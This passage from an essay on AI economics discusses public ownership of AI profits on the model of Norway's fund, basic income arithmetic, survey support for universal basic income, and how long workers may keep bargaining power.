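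Public ownership of AI could work similarly to Norway's fund. One of Kulveit's readers calculated that AI could finance a basic income at a much lower level of productivity if the public owned about a third of AI profits. For example, paying everyone $7,300 a year (the $20 a day cost of living used earlier) would take profits of about $22,000 per resident if the public owned a third of them, and $73,000 if it owned a tenth. Among the economists in the survey, 37.4 percent supported a universal basic income, compared with 47.9 percent of the public.

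People will find it easier to secure a share of the machines while employers and governments still need their labour. Workers may keep that bargaining power for decades if Jones and Tonetti are right about weak links, but could lose it in less than fifteen years if Bayesian Investor is right.
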